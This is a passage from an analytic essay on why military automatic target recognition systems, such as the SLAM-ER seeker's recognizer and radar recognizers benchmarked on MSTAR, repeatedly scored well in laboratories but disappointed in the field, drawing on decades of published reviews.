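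The flights were also limited because, for safety, most of the dives were shallower than a real missile's. Henry wrote that some targets did not suit the recognizer, and that the quality of the planning, the missile's altitude and its angle of approach could all affect the match. The team could test other angles and weather in a laboratory simulator with a real seeker, but it had infrared models of only five target areas, all of which test aircraft had already flown against. The simulator therefore could not show whether the recognizer would work in a new place.

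Accounts of the planning effort also differ. NAVAIR said the recognizer added only five minutes to mission planning, but Henry said obtaining and preparing the satellite images was labor-intensive. Both may be right if NAVAIR counted only time at the planning computer, with a suitable image already available.

The recognizer passed its operational test. Boeing (2002), which made the missile, announced that an independent Navy squadron had evaluated the recognizer at China Lake, California, and that the Navy had rated it "operationally effective and operationally suitable" in a report dated September 3. Defense Daily's *Standoff Land-Attack Missile-Expanded Response (SLAM-ER)* also reported that the Navy had completed the evaluation. All the missiles then in production had the recognizer, and the Navy was adding it to older ones.

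Boeing gave no hit rate. FlightGlobal reported four direct hits in five flights during an earlier operational test, held before the recognizer was added to the missile. Those hits show that a pilot could guide the missile accurately without the recognizer.

Henry's account of attacks on moving ships shows how much the fixed location helped. A planner couldn't mark a moving ship on a satellite image, so the pilot had to find it in the video. The camera swept from side to side in case the ship had left its expected position, so fast that the ship had often passed out of view before the pilot could stop the camera. Steering it back used up the last seconds of the flight and sometimes caused a miss.

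The camera swept faster when the pilot entered a larger uncertainty in the ship's position. Reducing this setting from the default of 6,250 feet to 2,000 feet narrowed the sweep from 5.3 degrees to 2.7 degrees in the same time, which roughly halved its speed. Further flights confirmed that smaller settings made the pilot's workload acceptable. The team had used cockpit simulators to design the controls, but it discovered the problem only when pilots flew the missile against real ships.

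The Tomahawk cruise missile also depends on knowing the terrain in advance. It corrects its course by comparing pictures of the ground with stored ones, so it recognizes landmarks along a planned route and does not search for vehicles. In the 2002 briefing, Lupo listed the Tomahawk as an example of a recognition system and concluded that template matching "provides a useful military capability".

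### Marks on a picture too large to search

In surveillance, a recognizer can be useful without being very accurate if it directs an analyst to the right part of a large image. Lupo's briefing describes RISTA II, an infrared sensor that flew on a drone over Camp Roberts, California, in July 1998. The sensor scanned a strip 120 degrees wide, and software on the ground marked possible targets in the images for people to examine.

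The sensor could resolve about one foot per pixel from 12,000 feet. At that angular resolution, a single 120-degree scan is about 25,000 pixels wide, 25 times the width of a 1,000-pixel display. Lupo estimated that a person might need two to three hours to search one large, cluttered image without help. In one example, a search for a multiple rocket launcher, Lupo reported that the recognizer "proved effective" in searching the images.

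Even a recognizer with many false alarms could save time in such a search. If it marked 60 places, an analyst who spent ten seconds on each could check them all in ten minutes. SAIP divided the work between computer and analyst in much the same way.

Lupo gave no detection rate or false-alarm count for RISTA II, so "effective" is the judgment of an engineer who favored the technology. But the briefing also listed improvements that recognition still needed, including a possible tenfold reduction in false alarms and the ability to cope with partly hidden and altered targets.

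### Results outside the public record

Some of the missing figures may be in classified reports. DOT&E's *FY 2001 Annual Report* was unclassified, and the office sent a separate classified annex to the Secretary of Defense and the congressional defense committees. The public therefore can't tell whether the annex's assessment of the recognizers was more or less favorable than the public report's.

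The published verdicts are also hard to interpret without the requirements they were based on. DOT&E reported that SADARM missed the required number of kills in 1998, but it published neither that number nor the number SADARM achieved, so readers cannot tell how large the shortfall was. The number of submunitions that passed over a vehicle without detecting it is also unclear. That number is needed to separate the recognizer's errors from failures caused by wind and breakdowns.

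The Navy's grade for SLAM-ER does not measure how well the recognizer would have done alone. Suppose the recognizer marked the correct aim point in 70 of 100 attacks and the pilot corrected 25 of the other 30. The missile would have the right aim point in 95% of attacks, and the Navy could reasonably call the system effective, although the figure without the pilot would be 70%. The Navy tested the missile with and without pilot intervention, but the public accounts give no success rate for either.

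Figures for shots at wrong targets are missing too. DOT&E's account of SADARM reports hits on howitzers, tanks and troop carriers, but not how many submunitions fired at rocks, wrecks or empty ground.

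## Why did successive reviews keep finding the same gap?

Few field results are public, so the longest record of the problem is the series of reviews that engineers wrote about their own discipline. In 1986 Bhanu reported that recognizers classified well on very limited data but raised too many false alarms in practice. Almost forty years later, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* reports that networks trained under standard operating conditions often do worse when the depression angle, the vehicle's equipment or the sensor changes. By then engineers had replaced nearly everything in the recognizers that Bhanu surveyed, including the features, the classifiers and the computers.

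### Six reviews and their remedies

| Review | Causes | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Bhanu (1986) | Signatures that don't repeat, lookalike clutter, hidden targets, few images, unused context | Context, knowledge-based systems, several sensors |
| Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) | Variable targets and clutter, cost of collecting enough data | Blended methods, simulated data, shared databases |
| Ratches and colleagues (1997) | No theory, no measure of clutter, features chosen by intuition | An "image science", sensor fusion, model-based recognition |
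| Lupo (2002) | Hidden and altered targets, false alarms in real scenes, short target lists | Model-based recognition, 3-D data, standard problem sets |
| Ratches (2011) | False alarms, no measure of clutter, variable targets, classified data | Recognition by parts, networked sensors, ideas from universities |
| *Fifty Years* (2025) | Sensitivity to operating conditions, scarce labeled images, nearly saturated benchmarks | Larger datasets, fairer benchmarks, shared code |

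The reports for two advisory bodies, the Defense Science Board and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, put their weight on independent testing instead.

The reviews are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Ratches was the lead author of one and the sole author of another, and recommended Bhanu's survey to readers. *Fifty Years* adds stronger evidence because it comes from China's National University of Defense Technology and covers radar and neural networks, while Bhanu and Ratches wrote mainly about American infrared systems.

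The reviews also kept returning to the same remedies, including the use of context. Bhanu's 1986 survey gives the example of a thermal image in which a detector marked many objects, only three of which were real targets. The computer could pick out those three by searching along the side of the road. In 1998, Dudgeon found almost no analysis of how much context could improve performance. In 2011, Ratches was still proposing a version of this remedy, in which a tank's computer would receive a report from an acoustic sensor elsewhere on the battlefield that the object it had marked was another tank.

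The reviewers also did not always mean the same thing by poor performance. Bhanu and *Fifty Years* compare results near the training conditions with results elsewhere, and the difference is the generalization gap. Ratches mostly compares what recognizers can do with what soldiers need. A recognizer with no generalization gap could still fall short of those needs if it were equally mediocre in all conditions.

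An explanation of the gap has to account for the high laboratory scores. The difficulty of recognition does not explain them by itself, because a hard problem would give low scores in the laboratory as well. An explanation of why the gap recurred also has to show why engineers got high laboratory scores and then disappointing field results with one new method after another.

### Too many conditions to sample

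Ratches and colleagues calculated that a television picture of 100,000 pixels with 32 gray levels can take about 10^150,000 different forms. Most of these are physically impossible, but there are still far too many possible pictures of a tank in a landscape to collect. Bhanu pointed out that backgrounds vary enormously even within one geographical area. Developers had to assume that the conditions missing from their samples resembled those included, and they had no theory for checking this.

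If unsampled variation causes the gap, the gap should appear with every method, whether the recognizer stores templates, predicts images or learns its own features, and it did. SAIP's template matcher rejected a tank of a type it had templates for because the tank carried rear fuel drums. Bhanu and Jones's local features worked less well on a second tank of the same type as the first, and the best networks lost more than half their accuracy when the scene changed.

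The sky contains much less clutter than the ground, yet NATO's 1998 proceedings called rapid and reliable identification of aircraft at long range "still a challenging problem", one the alliance had long studied. Changes in the target and its aspect angle can evidently make recognition difficult even without clutter such as trees and rocks.

This explanation would be doubtful if recognizers regularly kept their accuracy in new places. In the one good case on the public record, Lincoln Laboratory's 1995 system kept its low false-alarm rate when it moved from Stockbridge to Ayer. One success is compatible with the idea that results in a new place are unpredictable, but so are failures. A sharper test is whether anyone could predict how a recognizer would perform in a new place.

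### Why nobody could forecast field accuracy

Dudgeon's 1998 review for the Defense Department examined attempts to do this for radar. Most tried to calculate the best performance any recognizer could reach in a given situation. That would have helped someone decide whether to build a sensor, but forecasting one particular recognizer's score in the field takes a further step.

The central quantity is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible decision rule. For two equally common vehicle types and a feature x that takes a limited number of values, it is

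½ × Σ min[p(x | tank), p(x | truck)]

where p(x | tank) is the share of tanks with the value x. Take an invented feature with three values. It is low for 10% of tanks, medium for 30% and high for 60%. For trucks the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The smaller shares are 10%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 60%, so the Bayes error is 30%. No algorithm that uses only this feature can be right more than 70% of the time, however clever it is.

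The calculation is easy once the shares are known, but a developer has to estimate them from images. With ten levels per feature, five features have 100,000 possible combinations and twenty have 10²⁰. Dudgeon cites a warning that estimating such distributions directly is difficult with more than five dimensions and futile with more than twenty. A vehicle that covers 50 pixels supplies 50 numbers before the computer calculates any features.

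Engineers can avoid counting combinations by assuming a shape for the distribution, usually a bell curve. This makes the mathematics manageable, but the forecast is only as good as the assumption. Irving and Washburn, who worked on performance theory for MSTAR, calculated a limit on detection performance and compared it with the results of Lincoln Laboratory's recognizer on the real imagery from Stockbridge. The limit was too loose to be very useful. They concluded that their random background had "failed to capture the hostile characteristics of actual, heterogeneous clutter", such as treelines, shadows and man-made objects.

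Another approach, taken from information theory, treats the target's identity as a message and the sensor as a noisy channel. Garber and Zelnio used this idea to estimate how often a radar would confuse three types of aircraft based on their range profiles. Their estimates were "quite optimistic" compared with results from 1,512 measured radar returns.

Better assumptions would have helped, but there is also a mathematical obstacle. For any finite set of training images, some distribution is so complicated that an estimate of the Bayes error from those images would be hopelessly inadequate, because the distribution can vary between the sampled points in ways that the samples do not reveal. The only estimate guaranteed never to be too high is zero, which is useless. Engineers can often put an upper limit on a recognizer's error by restricting it to a simple rule, such as a straight dividing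 line between two groups of feature values. But such a limit assumes that future images come from the same population as the training images, and in the field they may not.

To make a forecast, an analyst also needs to know how common each condition will be. Dudgeon gives the example of a tank's gun. Crews often leave it pointing straight ahead, straight behind, or about ten degrees off center so that the driver can open the hatch. An engineer who didn't know this would assume that the gun is equally likely to point in any direction. An analyst can include those habits in the model but has to learn them first, and an enemy can change them.

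That left simulation, in which the computer draws many random examples and counts the errors. Dudgeon expected it to become more useful as computing got cheaper, but warned that it easily turns into running a recognizer on a large collection of images, which may give little insight into situations the collection doesn't contain. Dudgeon thought random models of the background were adequate for a grassy field, less than adequate for a mixture of fields, forest and rocks, and "possibly hopeless" for highly structured, man-made surroundings.

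One alternative was to let the recognizer adjust itself in the field. At Hughes, Doria was developing an infrared recognizer that took a required false-alarm rate from the user and changed its own thresholds to suit the current images. This approach predicts false alarms from battlefield images instead of laboratory ones, so the prediction at least reflects the actual background. The computer still needs a model of its own false alarms, though, and a low false-alarm rate is no use if the new thresholds also reject the tanks.

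Engineers could not forecast how accurate a system would be in the field, and this explains the recurring gap better than variation alone does. If they had been able to calculate the loss of accuracy in a new valley from measurements of the valley, they could have published that figure beside the laboratory score. Instead they had to test the system there. This explanation would be refuted by a model that repeatedly predicted field scores to within a few percentage points before the test. Dudgeon found no such model for radar in 1998, and Ratches still lacked a reliable measure of clutter in 2011.

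### Secret data and small collections

Secrecy kept many people who might have had new ideas from working on the problem. Ratches explains that both the imagery and the details of the sensor are typically classified, so a university group with foreign students could not use them. Outside researchers instead developed algorithms using imagery of civilian vehicles on American highways. Ratches considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to extrapolate from that work to realistic military scenarios.

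Restricted access to secret data doesn't fully explain the gap, because people who had access encountered it too. Ratches wrote that classified imagery was easy enough to obtain for those allowed to have it, and that the service laboratories collected it extensively. The same laboratories reported the excessive false alarms.

Public data did not narrow the gap either. The MSTAR release brought hundreds of researchers into the field, and their systems scored 99%, but on images of only fourteen vehicles on grass. Later collections are much larger. *Fifty Years* lists two from 2024 with more than 100,000 radar images each, mainly of ships, aircraft and structures such as bridges. Networks trained on the large ATRNet-STAR collection still did badly on scenes missing from the training images, so the number of images evidently matters less than the conditions they cover.

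Scarce data could still be the main cause of the gap. Nobody has publicly released a large collection of imagery showing military vehicles in many countries, seasons and states of camouflage, so outside researchers cannot tell how well a modern network trained on one would perform. If such a network performed well in a country missing from the collection, that would support this explanation.

Secrecy explains why outsiders repeated work that insiders knew would fail. It also weakens the reviews. Ratches wrote that recognizers were reliable enough for only a few military applications, but conceded that this was hard to substantiate without the classified literature.

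### From tanks to intentions

During the Cold War, planners feared that Soviet armor would pour through the Fulda Gap, a lowland corridor in Germany. A recognizer for that battle had to find tanks and recognize them well enough for someone to shoot. In 2002, Lupo asked for ten to a hundred times as many target classes. By 2011, according to Ratches, soldiers in cities wanted to know whether a person they had detected was hostile. They also wanted "fingerprinting", the ability to recognize a vehicle as the same one used earlier to plant a bomb.

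Scores could therefore rise for decades while users stayed dissatisfied. Ratches similarly says that the performance demanded of recognizers had grown significantly while their technical sophistication had not advanced rapidly.

Harder demands do not fully explain the gap, because reviewers kept reporting trouble with old tasks. In 2011 Ratches still found too many false alarms for stationary vehicles in a natural landscape, the same task the Army had used in its first terrain-board tests. *Fifty Years* still lists changes in viewing angle and configuration, which MSTAR's engineers had written down in 1996. Not every new demand made the work harder, either. Ratches thought that watching an area for hostile activity was potentially somewhat easier than aiming a helicopter's weapons, because a computer can start by looking for whatever has changed.

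Harder demands explain why automatic target recognition systems fell short of requirements, but not why they were less accurate in the field than in the laboratory, since a laboratory test of the harder task would be harder too.

### Information the sensor never recorded

Lupo argued for this explanation in one line of the 2002 briefing: "ATR cannot fabricate data that isn't there". Dudgeon and Lacoss had written in 1993 that the quality of the sensor's information ultimately limits performance. If two vehicles look the same at one-meter resolution, no algorithm can distinguish them using one such image.

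Dudgeon describes a calculation that illustrates this kind of limit. Irving, Washburn and Grimson modeled a radar detector that used only the positions of bright points in the image. They concluded that it could not meet their goal of finding 90% of the targets with one false alarm per 1,000 square kilometers. The limit applies to that detector, not the radar, because the image also records how bright the points are and where the shadow falls.

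If an image lacks the information needed to identify a target, people should fail on it too. In the Army's comparison with eight vehicle types, people did much better than the recognizers, so the images contained information that the recognizers did not use. But sharper radar images and added sensors produced some of the largest improvements in the public record, as one would expect if information had been missing. The two explanations may apply to different images.

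Dudgeon proposed using the Bayes error, the theoretical limit on performance, to decide where to spend money. If the best algorithm fell well short of the limit, the money should go to better algorithms. If it came close to the limit and still wasn't good enough, the money should go to a better sensor. Without a trustworthy estimate of the limit, experts had to guess. Lupo called resolution essential, while Ratches expected little from better cameras and sought improvement in the algorithms or in how their results were shown to the operator.

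Missing information mostly explains why targets are hard to recognize. When the sensor and distance are the same, it lowers laboratory and field scores alike. It widens the gap between them only when something in the field removes information that was present in training, as when a tree covers half a tank.

### Why the high scores kept coming back

Developers needed good scores to win contracts, researchers to publish, and program managers to defend their budgets. The easiest way to get them was to test under conditions close to those used in training. If the need for good scores affected how people tested, we would expect them to have chosen easy tests even when harder ones were available.

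Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list the most frequently cited versions of each MSTAR experiment. The leading ten-class version uses the same individual vehicles, identified by serial number, for training and testing. Another experiment with the same public images trains on one BMP-2 and one T-72 and tests on other vehicles of those types. Researchers could have made this second experiment the standard, but they didn't. Their wish to compare new methods with old ones may explain this as much as ambition does.

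The pressure also affected what engineers studied. Ratches and colleagues blamed the slow growth of theory on military requirements, which had pushed the field toward ad hoc solutions. Dudgeon observed that researchers liked developing algorithms, and that it took "some discipline" to work on performance prediction without lapsing into writing recognition code.

However, incentives can't explain why recognizers did badly in the field. The Army's testers at Fort Belvoir had no product to sell, and ATRNet-STAR was designed to vary the conditions, yet both reported poor results. Honest testing lowers laboratory scores to a believable level, but it doesn't improve the recognizers.

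The most convincing explanation for the recurring gap combines this pressure with variation the data did not cover and the inability to predict its effect. Performance fell when conditions differed from those in training, but engineers could not calculate the drop and the usual tests did not measure it. Each new method could therefore score well on the familiar test, attract money and users, and meet the untested conditions only later. Secrecy made this cycle harder for outsiders to see, while growing demands and missing information increased the disappointment.

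If this account is right, the gap should shrink, or at least stop being a surprise, where sponsors reward performance under changed conditions for many years and test each time on new images developers have not seen. MSTAR's evaluations were a start, but the public record of them is too limited to show whether either happened.

### The case that the problem is solvable

Dudgeon objected to the question of when engineers would solve "the ATR problem", because there are many such problems and some had already been solved. One of the solved problems was recognizing a known target on an even background, with enough contrast and resolution. *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting* (Alabaster and Lewis, 2005), a keynote for a NATO meeting on millimeter-wave radar, lists airborne fire-control radars, seekers for air-launched antitank missiles, and guided submunitions among existing systems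 that use automatic recognition.

Scores on controlled tests also improved, most clearly on the Army's terrain board, where recognition rose even as the scenes got harder. Dudgeon and Lacoss compared the field to speech recognition, which had needed decades of serious research before even simple applications appeared. The comparison is fair as a warning against giving up early, but it leaves out that tank crews don't want to be recognized, while people talking to a computer usually want to be understood.

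Systems in service are good evidence that a recognizer can be useful but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because people often do part of the recognition themselves by choosing where to aim the weapon.

Ratches accepted that recognizers performed usefully in low to medium clutter, so the pessimists and optimists disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A recognizer may already be good enough for someone who can choose where to use it, limit the list of targets and leave the final decision to an operator. The reviewers were mostly writing for soldiers who could not count on any of these conditions.
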